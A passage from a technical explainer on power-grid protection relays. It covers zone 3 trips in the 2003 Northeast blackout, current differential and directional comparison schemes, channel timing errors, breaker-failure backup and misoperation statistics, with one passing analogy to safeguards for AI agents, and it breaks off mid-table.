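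Sammis-Star tripped two seconds later, at 16:05:57, on a zone 3 relay, although there was no fault on the system. The line was carrying 130% of its emergency rating at low voltage, which reduced the ratio of voltage to current. It was also carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day. Reactive power sustains magnetic fields and does no useful work, and a large share of it makes a load look more like a faulted line. Engineers had given the relay a long reach so that it could also serve as backup, detecting a fault on the far side of a transformer at the Star substation if a breaker there failed. NERC judged that the relay operated as designed.

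The loss of Sammis-Star cut the 345,000-volt path into northern Ohio from the southeast, and the power moved to the remaining lines. FERC cites a joint US-Canada task force's finding that 14 lines at 345,000 and 138,000 volts disconnected that afternoon because of zone 3 relays, or zone 2 relays with similar settings. Several zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than 200% beyond their own lines and had no delay. Many of the disconnected lines were only overloaded, but the Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum line had a real fault to earth at about 16:08:59 and reclosed twice before a zone 3 relay tripped it again.

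For about three minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, the network settled after each loss. NERC describes this stage as a "domino" effect, in which each shift of power overloaded more lines. From about 16:10:38 the generators began to swing against one another, and power surges tripped lines across the region. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down, and tens of millions of people had lost power.

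Zone 3's delay did not prevent these trips, because no breaker further along was about to clear the overload on Sammis-Star. When that line tripped, the current in other lines rose, which brought them closer to tripping.

### New limits, and what they leave open

NERC attributes the blackout to FirstEnergy's failure to notice what was happening on its own network and to trim its trees, and to poor support from the regional coordinators. It does not count the relays among the causes, but they left operators little time to respond. The Dale-West Canton line had stayed in service for about 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. If the lines that failed next had stayed in service as long, operators might have had time to reduce the load by disconnecting some customers.

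NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* told transmission line owners to check every zone 3 relay at 230,000 volts and above by September 2004 and, by the end of 2005, to correct any that could trip on load. A relay should not trip at currents up to 150% of the line's emergency rating, with the voltage at 85% of normal and a phase angle of 30 degrees between voltage and current. This means it should not trip even when the impedance falls to 0.85 / 1.5, or about 57%, of its value at the emergency rating and normal voltage.

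NERC's *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008) made this a general requirement for relays that can respond to load, and FERC approved it in March 2010. The standard lists 13 ways to comply, including setting the relay above 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for loading that lasts about four hours, or above 115% of its 15-minute rating.

FERC had also considered a maximum reach for zone 3, but dropped the idea. One transmission company pointed out that a reach of several times the line's impedance is harmless on a short line but would restrict the load on a long one. NERC and others warned that cutting the reach would leave more faults uncleared. FERC instead accepted that the owner must install breaker-failure protection at the local substation if a remote relay cannot both meet the load limits and provide adequate backup. With modern relays, engineers can also cut the load region out of the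 circle and keep the long reach towards faults.

The limits might have kept Sammis-Star in service, since 130% is below the 150% threshold, but the line's heavy reactive flow may have pushed its angle outside the 30 degrees the test assumes. The limits would have helped less with lines that tripped later. When the East Lima-Fostoria Central line tripped at 16:09:06, the voltage had already fallen to about 80%, below the level used in the test.

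FERC also ordered NERC to write a second standard, on relays that trip during stable power swings, which are oscillations between generators that die away by themselves. FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard* followed up on that order. In comments before the order, WECC had argued that load limits would also protect against swings, because there would have been no large swings without the early trips on overload. FERC replied that load limits would not have prevented the trips that spread the blackout. The first trips in Ohio came minutes before the swings began, which supports WECC's argument about those trips but doesn't show that load limits would be enough in a disturbance that begins with a swing.

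Several utilities objected that tripping overloaded lines has benefits. TAPS, a group of utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines, said that distance relays are often the only protection for equipment loaded beyond its emergency rating, and that damaged equipment means longer outages. E.ON cited public safety, because an overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground. NERC had argued earlier that an overload as brief as those in the cascade does not heat a line enough to justify tripping it. Sag was not an issue on Sammis-Star, because substation equipment set the line's rating. The standard also exempts overload protection that gives operators at least 15 minutes to respond, so owners can still protect a line against slow heating.

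PSEG, a utility group in New Jersey, suggested that the blackout may have stopped only because lines tripped unexpectedly. FERC answered that the trips in Ohio and Michigan had sped up its spread, but added that relays on two long lines in Pennsylvania tripped quickly and helped separate the part of the grid that blacked out from the part that recovered. PSEG was therefore partly right, because tripping a line without a fault can contain a collapse if the line is in the right place. FERC told NERC to consider planned separation of this kind in the new standard.

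A zone 3 relay on an overloaded line has no information about where splitting the grid would help. Its delay gives relays nearer a fault time to trip first. If none of them trips, a breaker may have jammed, or there may never have been a fault. The delay sets the order in which relays trip but doesn't check whether a fault exists. A relay that compares readings from both ends of the line can make that check.

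## How does a differential scheme locate a fault and trip at once?

A differential scheme adds the currents entering a zone and subtracts those leaving it. By Kirchhoff's current law, the result is zero if every path into and out of the zone has a sensor. If the result is not zero, current is leaving by some other path inside the zone, and the relay can trip without waiting for any other device.

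Engineers call this the Merz-Price principle, after Charles Merz and Bernard Price, who worked together in Britain in the early twentieth century. In its original form, wires join the current transformers at the two ends of the zone. The transformers' scaled-down currents circulate through these wires, and only the difference between them flows through the relay. *Current Differential Protection*, a chapter of a relay manual, describes how modern relays convert the currents to numbers and calculate the differential current for each of the three phases.

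### An imbalance puts the fault inside the boundary

Suppose a line carries 800 amperes of load from west to east. The relay at the west end measures +800 and the one at the east end −800, so the sum is zero. If the load doubles, both readings double and the sum is still zero. A short circuit beyond the east end might drive 8,000 amperes through the line, but that current also leaves at the east end, so the sum remains zero. Only a fault on the line itself makes the sum nonzero. Current then flows in from both ends, and the sum is the total fault current.

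A differential scheme can distinguish two faults that a distance relay could confuse. Suppose two 40-ohm lines run in a row, with one fault 38 ohms from relay A, on line 1, and the other 42 ohms away, on line 2. The source at each outer end has a reactance of 10 ohms. The fault on line 1 draws about 1,660 amperes from the west and 1,530 from the east, so the differential current of line 1 is about 3,190 amperes. The fault on line 2 draws about 1,530 amperes from the west, but this current enters line 1 at one end and leaves at the other, so the differential current of line 1 is zero.

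The positions of the current transformers fix the boundary of the zone, so it does not shift with source strength or line impedance. *Useful Applications for Differential Relays With Both KCL and ATB 87 Elements* (Hostetler, Thompson and Hargrave, 2024) concludes that a differential relay therefore needs no coordination with devices outside its zone. An engineer can set it without working out the delay of every relay downstream.

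The sum does not show where inside the zone the fault is. The fault's position changes how much current comes from each end of the line, but the breakers at both ends have to open wherever it is. The sum also does not show the cause, since a lightning strike, a fallen tree and a factory connected halfway along the line without a sensor can all produce an imbalance.

A differential relay would not have tripped the Sammis-Star line in August 2003, because the heavy load that entered at one end left at the other. It would not have tripped however long the overload lasted, so a line that can overheat needs other protection against overheating. Power swings also have little or no effect on the method, according to *Tutorial on Operating Characteristics of Microprocessor-Based Multiterminal Line Current Differential Relays* (Kasztenny, Benmouyal and colleagues, 2011).

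### A threshold that rises with the current

In practice, the sum is rarely exactly zero, and most of the errors grow with the current. A fixed threshold high enough to tolerate the errors during a large external fault would miss small faults inside the zone. Relays therefore use restraint, which raises the threshold as the current through the zone grows. For a zone with N boundary currents, a common form is

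I_DIF = |I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N|

I_RST = |I₁| + |I₂| + … + |I_N|

The differential current I_DIF is a sum that counts direction, so currents passing through the zone cancel, while the restraint current I_RST adds only their magnitudes. The relay trips if I_DIF exceeds both a fixed minimum (the pickup) and a set percentage (the slope) of I_RST.

The table shows four cases with a slope of 30% and a pickup of 0.2 kiloamperes (kA). A relay "holds" when it does not trip.

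| Case | Readings at the two ends (kA) | Difference (kA) | Restraint (kA) | 30% of restraint (kA) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External fault, with measurement error | 10 in, 9 out | 1 | 19 | 5.7 | Holds |
| Internal fault | 6 in, 4 in | 10 | 10 | 3 | Trips |
| Small internal fault, light load | 0.6 in, 0.2 out | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.24 | Trips |
| Small internal fault, heavy load | 2.2 in, 1.8 out | 0.4 | 4 | 1.2 | Holds |

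For the external fault, the current leaving should equal the current entering, so the missing 1 kA is a measurement error. The relay would not trip until the outgoing reading fell to about 5.4 kA, an error of 46%. For the large internal fault, the difference is more than three times the threshold.

The last two rows show that restraint makes the relay less sensitive. The fault draws 400 amperes in both, but the relay misses it under heavy load. Such faults occur, for example, when a line touches a tree or when dry or rocky soil under a tower resists the flow of current. Kasztenny and colleagues note that they rarely endanger the network or its equipment, but lines run through public places, where an undetected fault can injure people.

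Many relays therefore run a second comparison on sequence currents, which measure how far the three phases are out of balance. A fault to earth on one phase produces these currents, but an ordinary load produces almost none because it draws nearly equal currents on all three phases. Since load adds almost nothing to either the difference or the restraint, this comparison can detect a small fault even when the line is heavily loaded.

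The same slope can give different thresholds in different relays, because some use the largest single current as the restraint instead of the sum. In the first case above, the restraint would then be 10 kA and the threshold 3 kA instead of 5.7 kA.

With the summed form, a slope above 100% would disable the relay, because the difference can never exceed the restraint. Even for an internal fault, the difference equals the restraint only if the currents from both ends are exactly in phase, which they seldom are, so the slope has to stay somewhat below 100%. Many relays have a low slope for moderate currents and a steeper one for large currents, where errors grow faster. The manual for the *L30 Line Current Differential System* gives ranges of 1% to 50% for the low slope and 1% to 70% for the steeper one. ABB combines a sensitive, restrained stage with a second stage that trips instantaneously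 at a high differential current.

### False imbalance from sensors and from the line itself

Kasztenny and colleagues trace false differential current to several sources, and restraint does not deal equally well with all of them.

The first is saturation of a current transformer, which reduces the current the relay receives and makes it appear to run ahead of the true current. In one of the tutorial's examples, an external fault drives 19 units of current through a line. The transformer at one end saturates so badly that the relay receives only 1.9 units from it, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The difference is then 19.1 units and the restraint 20.9. The relay would need a slope of more than 91.4% to avoid tripping, which leaves little room below 100%. For one of the sequence comparisons in the same fault, the figure is 98.5%.

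Charging current is different because it really does enter the line without coming out. The line and the ground beneath it act as a long capacitor, which the alternating voltage keeps charging and discharging. The tutorial gives a charging current of 230 amperes for a 275,000-volt line with a total length of 300 kilometres. *Modern Line Current Differential Protection Solutions* (Miller, Burger and colleagues, 2009) reports that at 765,000 volts it ranges from several hundred to over 1,000 amperes and can exceed the load current or even the fault current.

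Restraint does not help when operators energise a line from one end, because the only current is then the charging current at that end. The difference equals the restraint, so the ratio is 100%. The line also briefly draws an inrush current, with peaks well above the steady charging current.

Engineers can set the pickup above the charging current, but the relay then misses smaller faults. The relay can instead record the steady difference and subtract it. This fails during the inrush because the recorded value doesn't match the inrush current. It also fails when operators switch the line off, because the relay subtracts the old value from zero and trips on the result.

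The most accurate method calculates the charging current from the voltage, by multiplying the line's capacitance by the rate at which the average voltage changes. On a line with three ends, each relay multiplies a third of the capacitance by the rate of change of its own voltage, and subtracts the result from its measured current before sending it. The shares add up to the total, so the relays do not have to exchange voltages. If one end has no voltage sensor, the other two each use half the capacitance. In a simulation of energising the 275,000-volt line, this method removed most of the false difference.

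Here, besides relying on conservation, the relay has to predict how much current a healthy line will appear to lose. Its sensitivity depends partly on how accurate that prediction is.

### Sending the readings and lining them up

At a busbar or a generator, all the sensors are close together, so one relay can sample every current at the same instant. The ends of a transmission line may be hundreds of miles apart, so each end has its own relay, and the relays have to exchange readings.

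Old schemes sent the currents over pilot wires, which weakened the signal so much that they suited only very short lines. Digital channels removed that limit, but many carry only 64,000 bits per second, a capacity that telephone engineers chose for a voice call. That leaves about 267 bits for each quarter of a 60-hertz cycle, and every message needs 50 to 80 bits for addresses, timing and error checks. Miller and colleagues describe a design that sends a message every 3 milliseconds. Just over 100 bits of each message hold three successive current samples for each phase and a summary of the restraint currents.

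Faults in the communications network can make a healthy line appear faulty. If a channel loops back by accident, a relay receives its own current reading instead of the remote one. It then adds 800 amperes to 800 amperes, and ordinary load looks the same as an internal fault. A cross-connection that delivers another line's readings has a similar effect. Each message therefore includes an address, so that a relay can reject data from the wrong source, and a check code that reveals most corrupted bits.

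Timing errors are harder to detect. The relay has to combine readings from the same instant, so it needs a measure of how long each message took to arrive. In the usual method, called ping-pong, it times a message and its reply, then takes half the total as the delay in each direction. If the outward trip takes 4 milliseconds and the return takes 6, the relay uses 5 for each and misaligns the readings by 1 millisecond. The error is always half the difference between the two delays.

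At 60 hertz, one millisecond is 360 × 60 × 0.001 = 21.6 degrees of a cycle. Two equal currents that should cancel are now 21.6 degrees away from cancelling, and the false difference for a through current I is

I_DIF = 2 × I × sin(21.6° / 2) = 0.37 × I

So a channel asymmetry of 2 milliseconds produces a false difference of about 37% of the current passing through the line. The same formula gives the other rows below. The restraint is twice the through current, so each value in the last column is half the value to its left.

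| Difference between the two delays (ms) | Alignment error (ms) | Phase error | False difference, share of through current | False difference, share of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10.8° | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 21.6° | 37% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 32.4° | 56% | 28% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 43.2° | 74% | 37% |

A relay with a 30% slope tolerates 3 milliseconds of channel asymmetry, with almost no margin for other errors, but trips at 4. With 4 milliseconds of asymmetry, 800 amperes of ordinary load produce a false difference of about 590 amperes against a threshold of 480, so the relay disconnects the line even though there is no fault anywhere. Tziouvaras, Altuve and colleagues (2002) say in *Line Differential Protection with an Enhanced Characteristic* that the asymmetry of real channels is typically less than 2 milliseconds and rarely 3 to 5. A 30% slope is therefore enough for typical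 channels but not for the worst of the rare ones.

Misalignment can also make a real fault look smaller than it is. Kasztenny and colleagues give the example of an internal fault fed by 2 units of current from one end and 3 from the other, 60 degrees apart. The true difference is 4.36 units, but an alignment error of 2 milliseconds in the unfavourable direction reduces the measured difference by 27%, to 3.20.

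Tziouvaras and colleagues propose a relay that treats angle and size separately. It divides the remote current by the local one. When current passes through the line, the two are equal and opposite, so the ratio has a size of 1 and an angle of 180 degrees. For an internal fault, the angle is usually much closer to zero. The relay trips when the ratio leaves a region around 1 and 180 degrees and the differential current also exceeds the pickup.

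A timing error rotates the ratio of the two currents without changing its magnitude. The engineer can therefore make the region wide enough in angle to absorb the rotation, while keeping it narrow in magnitude so that the relay still responds when the currents differ in size. Percentage restraint combines angle and magnitude errors in one number, so extra tolerance for bad timing always reduces sensitivity. The ratio applies directly only to two currents, so relays for lines with more than two ends must first reduce their readings to an equivalent pair. According to Kasztenny and colleagues, both methods reach their limit as the phase error approaches 90 degrees, or about 4 milliseconds at 60 hertz.

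Satellite-synchronized clocks at both ends avoid the ping-pong assumption. Many engineers are reluctant to make protection depend on satellite time, because the relay can lose the signal and an attacker can jam or fake it. Newer systems distribute time over ground communications networks and keep working if the satellite signal fails. Kasztenny and colleagues conclude that the differential method "cannot be reliably applied" without either a consistently symmetrical channel or an acceptable external clock.

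### Recognising an external fault before the sensors fail

High slopes and wide regions make the relay less sensitive all the time, although it needs the extra security only occasionally. Modern relays avoid much of this loss of sensitivity by detecting external faults as they begin.

A current transformer takes time to saturate, so it reproduces the current well for the first few milliseconds of a fault. If the fault is inside the zone, the difference and the restraint rise together from the start. If it is outside, the restraint jumps while the difference stays near zero, and a false difference appears only when the core saturates. In the tutorial's simulation of an external fault, the false difference appeared after 5 milliseconds.

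The detector looks for this order of events. In one version, it operates if the restraint rises by more than a set amount and the difference rises by less than a set fraction of that rise. This must hold for three sixteenths of a cycle, about 3 milliseconds at 60 hertz. For a fixed period afterwards, the relay needs a larger difference to trip. It may switch to a steeper slope, or add to the restraint the harmonics (distortions of the smooth wave) that a saturated transformer produces.

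The relay may also wait briefly before tripping. In the same simulation, the difference in one sequence comparison momentarily reached 100% of the restraint, so no usable slope could have prevented a trip. The peak soon passed, and a short delay would outlast it. The delay lets the relay's own measurement recover, unlike a grading margin, which gives another breaker time to open. The relay waits only after signs of an external fault, so it still trips immediately for an ordinary internal fault. However, if a second fault occurs inside the zone during that period, the relay responds more slowly or with less sensitivity.

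The detector works only if the relay can measure the through current. Many lines connect to a substation through two breakers, and a fault on the far side of one can draw a large current in through one breaker and out through the other, with little of it flowing through the line. Kasztenny and colleagues work through such a case, in which one current transformer saturates and delivers half the true current. If the wiring adds the two breaker currents before they reach the relay, most of the through current disappears from the restraint, and the relay needs a slope of 92.5% to avoid tripping. If the relay measures each breaker separately, a slope of 48.9% is enough.

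The relay at the other end of the line does not directly measure that through current. In Miller and colleagues' design, the relay next to the fault detects it and sets a single bit in its next message, and every other relay on the line then raises its restraint as well. The method requires the current transformers to work properly for only the first 3 milliseconds of the fault.

### How fast differential relays operate

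The L30 manual gives an operating time of 1.0 to 1.5 cycles, or 17 to 25 milliseconds at 60 hertz. Tziouvaras and colleagues report less than one cycle for their design, and Siemens gives a minimum of 9 milliseconds for its SIPROTEC 7SD87 relay. For a fault near one end of a line, the distance relay at the other end typically waits a third of a second before tripping. The slowest of these differential relays takes less than a tenth of that time, wherever the fault is on the line.

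*Centralized Line Differential Protection Using Inter-Substation Process Bus* (Stachel, Schumacher and colleagues) describes a Swiss field test in December 2025, in which engineers caused a real short circuit by using a drone to lay a wire across a 50,000-volt line. The differential relays at the two ends issued trip commands after 7 and 12 milliseconds. Each also sent the other a message, which took 2 milliseconds, so both could have tripped within 10. The distance relay in regular service at one end took 27 milliseconds, though part of the gap reflects its age, as relays of that type have been in use for over 20 years. A few days later, falling ice caused short circuits on the same line and on a parallel one. The differential relays, which engineers had connected only for observation, detected the faults on their own line in less than 10 milliseconds and issued no trip commands during the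 few faults elsewhere.

A fault launches surges that travel along the line at nearly the speed of light. The fastest differential schemes, called travelling-wave schemes, compare the surges that arrive at each end, so they do not have to wait to measure a 60-hertz current. *Time-Domain Line Protection*, a product page from the manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), gives an operating time of 1 to 5 milliseconds, depending on the length of the line. The scheme needs its own optical fibre between the two relays.

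In September 2019 the scheme operated during a real fault on a 109-mile, 345,000-volt line in New Mexico. T&D World's *PNM Line Fault Cleared in 25 Milliseconds with SEL Tech* reports that it took 1.56 milliseconds, about 6% of the time needed to clear the fault. The breakers took most of the rest to interrupt the current. Reducing a relay's time from 20 milliseconds to 2 is therefore worthwhile, but reducing it further would hardly shorten the fault unless the breakers also became faster.

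### What the method needs, and the backup it lacks

Differential protection needs a quantity that balances, a sensor at every boundary crossing, a common time reference, a reliable communication channel, and breakers at the boundary.

The currents on a line or busbar balance because charge is conserved, but a safeguard for AI agents may not have a quantity that balances so reliably. Even in a power network, engineers sometimes have to look for one. A transformer that steps 138,000 volts down to 13,800 might take in 100 amperes and deliver 1,000, so the currents do not balance. Hostetler and colleagues explain that the relay instead has to compare the current in each winding multiplied by that winding's number of turns. This balance depends on the magnetic core, and it fails briefly when operators energise the transformer and the core draws a large current on one side only. The relay has to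 check for this inrush, which delays its trips. Engineers add a second element that skips the checks, but they must set it above the largest inrush, so it responds only to severe faults.

The need for a sensor at every crossing is harder to meet when a zone has more connections. Miller and colleagues mention lines with five taps, which supply factories or local substations and give the line seven ends. If one tap has no sensor, its load always appears as differential current. The engineer then has to raise the pickup above that load, and the relay can no longer detect smaller faults.

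If the channel fails, the relay cannot form the sum at all, so line differential relays traditionally include distance protection to fall back on.

A differential scheme can locate a fault more precisely than its breakers can isolate it. Hostetler and colleagues consider a busbar section and a transformer with a current transformer between them but no breaker. Two differential elements can identify which one contains the fault, but both elements have to trip the same breakers, so the healthy part loses its supply too.

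A differential relay provides no backup for neighbouring zones, because it ignores faults outside its own zone even when nothing else has cleared them. If a fault occurs on the next line and the breaker there jams, the fault current continues to enter the healthy line at one end and leave at the other. The currents still sum to zero, so the relay does not trip, however long the fault lasts. A time-graded relay in the same place would trip when its delay ran out.

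This drawback influenced what utilities installed. Tziouvaras and colleagues cite a survey published in 1988 that found 116 US utilities protected about 80% of their most important lines by directional comparison, where the relays at each end exchange only the direction of the fault. They say the method was popular mainly because it does not need much from the channel and has built-in redundancy and backup. Channels have since improved, so the first reason matters less, and Stachel and colleagues now describe line differential protection as a preferred method at all voltage levels. The Swiss utility in their test uses it on all its high-voltage lines, but runs distance protection in parallel.

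## How are the two routes combined in power networks, and how do the combinations fail?

In directional comparison, distance relays avoid most of their usual delay by exchanging a single yes-or-no signal. Engineers also use time-graded protection as backup for differential relays, in case a breaker jams or a communication channel fails.

### One bit from the other end

In the earlier example of two 40-ohm lines, relay A is at the west end of line 1, relay B is at its east end, and relay C is just beyond B at the start of line 2. On its own, relay A cannot reliably distinguish a fault 38 ohms away, on line 1, from one 42 ohms away, on line 2, so it has to wait a third of a second.

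Relay B can distinguish the two faults immediately because the first is in front of it, on line 1, and the second is behind it. It uses the angle between voltage and current, which shifts by about 180 degrees when the current flows the other way, so it does not need an accurate distance to the fault.

Engineers use relay B's answer in one of two ways. In the permissive form, each relay sends a message when it detects a fault in front of it, and trips if it also receives such a message from the other end. In the blocking form, a relay sends a message when it detects a fault behind it. The relay at the other end trips if it detects a fault in front of it and no blocking message arrives within a short wait.

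*Permissive or Blocking Pilot Protection Schemes?* (Kasztenny, Mynam and colleagues, 2020) explains that the wait has to cover the slowest possible message, any difference in speed between the two relays, and a margin. Pond and colleagues give a typical range of 0.75 to 2 cycles, or 13 to 33 milliseconds at 60 hertz. This is still a grading delay, but it allows time for a message to arrive instead of for a breaker to operate, so it is at most about a tenth of the usual zone 2 delay.

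In both forms, relay A must respond to faults slightly beyond the end of its line, usually up to about 120% of the line's impedance, which is 48 ohms here. In the blocking form, relay B must then detect every fault within the first 8 ohms of line 2. If it covers only the first 6 ohms, it sends no blocking message for a fault 47 ohms from relay A, and relay A trips line 1 for a fault on line 2.

Relays that exchange a single bit can also trip a healthy line, because the bit doesn't show which measurement it came from. When a fault unbalances the three phases, a relay may judge its direction from several components of the current. Kasztenny and colleagues describe a fault on a parallel line that drives two of these components through the healthy line in opposite directions. One component then indicates a forward fault at the west end, and the other does so at the east end. If each relay sends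 "forward" when any component indicates a forward fault, both send it, and the healthy line trips. Engineers can prevent this by giving each component its own bit, or by letting a reverse indication override a forward one.

### What a lost message does

Suppose the channel loses any message from relay B. The result at relay A depends on the form of the scheme and the place of the fault:

| Fault | Permissive form | Blocking form |
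|---|---|---|
| On line 1, 38 ohms from relay A | Permission does not arrive, so relay A trips only after its zone 2 delay of 0.33 s | Relay B had no message to send, so relay A trips correctly after the short wait |
| On line 2, 42 ohms from relay A | Relay B had no message to send, so relay A correctly holds | The blocking message does not arrive, so relay A trips the healthy line |

The permissive form loses dependability, at least for fast tripping, and the blocking form loses security. Kasztenny and colleagues say that when everything works, the only difference in performance is that the permissive form is faster.

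Utilities often chose between blocking and permissive schemes according to the communication channel. An older method, power line carrier, sends the signal along the conductors of the protected line, where a short circuit can weaken or destroy it. This matters little in a blocking scheme, which needs the signal only when the fault is somewhere else. A permissive scheme needs the signal when the fault is on the protected line, so engineers can add a rule that treats a sudden loss of signal as permission to trip for the next 100 to 200 milliseconds. They assume that a fault on that line is the most likely reason for the loss.

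A permissive scheme can also fail when one end cannot detect the fault, because its breaker is open or there is little generation behind it, and so never sends permission. The usual remedy is for the relay at the weak end to echo the permission it receives, provided that it detects no fault behind it and, in many designs, that the voltage is abnormal. But the scheme then has the same weakness as a blocking scheme, because it depends on the weak end detecting every external fault. Pond and colleagues mention a false trip on a permissive scheme in Massachusetts, where a current-transformer error disrupted the coordination of very sensitive directional elements. Some utilities have switched the echo off.

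Because digital channels carry several bits, relays can also send both kinds of message. In the crossover scheme that Kasztenny and colleagues propose, a relay trips at once if permission arrives, and otherwise trips after the wait unless a blocking message arrives. Most internal faults then clear without the wait, so the engineer can accept a longer one. As with the blocking form, though, a fault on the next line can trip this one if the channel has already failed.

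Low-voltage switchgear in factories and large buildings also uses blocking, called zone-selective interlocking. A breaker that detects a fault sends a signal to the breaker upstream, which then keeps to its normal graded delay. If the upstream breaker detects a fault but receives no signal, the fault must lie between the two breakers, so the upstream breaker trips almost immediately. If the signal wire is broken, the upstream breaker trips too early, as it would after a lost blocking message, and cuts off every circuit below it.

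### Blocking messages that did not block

*Performance Issues With Directional Comparison Blocking Schemes*, by Stevens, Fischer and Kasztenny, describes five field cases from a 50-hertz network. Stevens worked for Powerlink, the transmission company in Queensland, and the other two worked for the relay manufacturer SEL. Powerlink's blocking schemes had performed very well for faults on the lines they protected, but they had also tripped several healthy lines when faults occurred nearby.

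In the first case, bird droppings caused an insulator to flash over to earth on one of two parallel lines. The faulted line tripped correctly, but the healthy one tripped too. The fault was close to a substation with four earthed transformers, which carried most of the earth-fault current, so little of it flowed in the healthy line. The relay at the remote end of that line was about three times as sensitive to this current as the relay that should have blocked it. The less sensitive relay's distance element detected the fault, but a minimum-current check stopped the blocking message.

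Standard tests afterwards found nothing wrong because they used a mixture of currents that was not present in this fault. The utility matched the sensitivity of the two relays and added the minimum-current settings to its commissioning tests.

In the second case, the utility had replaced one of two old relays on a line with a faster digital model, which made the pair less secure. When a surge arrester failed on another line, the new relay detected the fault 13 milliseconds before the old relay at the other end, which was responsible for sending the blocking signal. The signal arrived 2 milliseconds before the new relay's wait ended, but the new relay needed longer than that to register it, so it tripped.

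The remedy was to make the wait as long as the rules on fault clearance allowed. Stevens and colleagues start from a limit of 6 cycles for clearing a fault at the remote end. They subtract 2 cycles for the breaker, 0.25 for an auxiliary relay and 1 for a fast relay to detect the fault. That leaves 2.75 cycles, or 55 milliseconds, for the wait. The longer wait did little harm on this line because a differential scheme ran in parallel and would normally clear internal faults first.

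In another case, a relay tripped wrongly even though the blocking message arrived 10 milliseconds before the deadline. An engineer had added custom logic to the relay, and the order of the logic's steps delayed the message's processing by 12 milliseconds. Reordering the steps saved 5 milliseconds.

In one of the remaining two cases, an earth fault affected a single phase, and the distance scheme correctly opened only that phase, ready to reclose it. When the distance element reset, it released a second scheme, which opened all three phases and prevented the single-phase reclosing. The remedies included lengthening the second scheme's wait from 40 to 150 milliseconds. In the other case, the communications department had deliberately slowed blocking messages to between 15 and 20 milliseconds because it applied a specification meant for a different kind of signal. One record shows a message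 arriving with only 2 milliseconds to spare.

In the healthy-line trips that the paper explains, one relay never sent its message, and others received theirs in time but acted on it too late. None of these trips came from a message lost in the channel. Testing each relay separately would not reveal most of these problems, because they arose from differences between the two ends or from the delay between receiving a message and using it.

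Stevens and colleagues recommend checking the healthy lines after every nearby fault, to see how much of the wait was left when the blocking message arrived. Engineers tend to examine only the faulty line. The records can also be incomplete, because the relay that failed to block does not trip and may not have detected the fault. Stevens and colleagues also ask whether, given modern channels, permissive or differential schemes should replace blocking as the first choice.

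### A jammed breaker

Even a perfect decision to trip is useless if the breaker does not open. Suppose differential relays protect line 1, a short circuit occurs 38 ohms from relay A, and breaker B jams. The times below are illustrative, in milliseconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The short circuit begins, and current flows into it from both ends of line 1 |
| 20 | The differential relays signal breakers A and B to open, and a breaker-failure timer starts for breaker B |
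| 60 | Breaker A has interrupted the current from the west, but current from line 2 still flows through breaker B |
| 150 | The timer runs out with current still flowing, and the scheme trips the other breakers on the same busbar, including breaker C |
| 190 | Those breakers have opened, and the fault current stops |

The first two steps are realistic. Bruno, Yoklavich and colleagues (2024), in *Protection System for a Collector Substation That Interconnects an Inverter-Based Resource*, report a busbar fault at a solar plant in which the differential relay tripped after 14 milliseconds and the fault ended after 60. The total is also within the 100 to 200 milliseconds that Hodder, Kasztenny and Fischer (2012), in *Backup Considerations for Line Current Differential Protection*, give for breaker failure.

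The timer in this example allows breaker B a grading margin of 90 milliseconds beyond the time it should need.

Relay D, at the far end of line 2, measures 42 ohms during this fault, which is inside its zone 2. Its timer starts when the fault begins and is set to 333 milliseconds. The breaker-failure scheme stops the current well before then, so relay D resets. If its delay had been 150 milliseconds, it would have tripped the far end of line 2 before the local scheme finished. Hodder and colleagues say a zone 2 delay of about 200 to 250 milliseconds is normally long enough to avoid this.

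If the battery at the middle substation has failed, neither relay B nor the breaker-failure scheme can open any breakers there. Line 2's differential relays would not trip for a fault outside their zone. Only relay D's time-graded function would cut off the current from the east, and relays at the far ends of any other lines into the substation would have to do the same. Relay A could not use its differential function either, because the relay at the other end of its line would not be working.

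### When the differential channel fails

The simplest precaution is a second channel, which the relays switch to automatically if the first fails. On a line with three ends and three links, the relays can also keep working after losing one link. One relay still receives all the readings, so it does the calculation and sends a trip signal to the other two. This takes slightly longer than when all three links work.

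If the readings stop altogether, Hodder and colleagues list four kinds of backup, in descending order of performance:

1. Directional comparison needs only a simple yes-or-no channel, but that channel must be separate from the one that failed.
2. Zone 1 extension lets a distance relay trip at once for faults up to 120% of the line's length. It needs no channel, but it also disconnects the line for a fault just beyond the far end. When the breaker opens, the reach drops to between 70% and 80%, so the line can reclose without tripping again if the neighbouring fault is still there.
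3. Stepped distance protection is selective, but it is slow for faults near the far end.
4. Time-overcurrent protection is hard to coordinate on a transmission line, and engineers use it mainly for faults that draw too little current for a distance relay.

The engineer also has to decide when this backup should be active. If it always runs alongside the differential scheme, no time is lost when the channel fails, but the backup can trip by mistake during events that would not trip the differential scheme, such as power swings. If it starts only when the relay detects that the differential scheme is unavailable, it adds few false trips, but an intermittent channel may delay that detection, so a fault can last far longer than planned or go uncleared. On a three-ended line, a compromise is to activate the backup as soon as the first link fails, while the differential scheme still works.

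Some networks do not accept slow backup as the only protection. On Ontario's most important lines, the utility installs two complete protection systems. If both lose the ability to trip instantly, operators have to take the healthy line out of service, even when time-delayed protection still works, because a slow trip during a fault could make the wider grid unstable.

### What service records show

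In North America, utilities report each misoperation, meaning a failure to trip, a slow trip or an unnecessary trip. Regional bodies calculate the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by the number of times protection operated. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives a rate of 4.55% for the western grid, the lowest in five years. Its breakdown by cause covers 214 misoperations, which implies about 4,700 operations.

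ReliabilityFirst's region, which covers much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic area, had 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations in 2024, or 7.22% (Teafatiller, *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities*). That is about half the 277 misoperations in 2016 (ReliabilityFirst, *2025 Misoperation Assessment*, 2025).

Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in 2025. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6% in 2024 for the MRO region, in the middle of the continent, and projects a similar rate for 2025.

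| Region and year | Rate | Leading causes |
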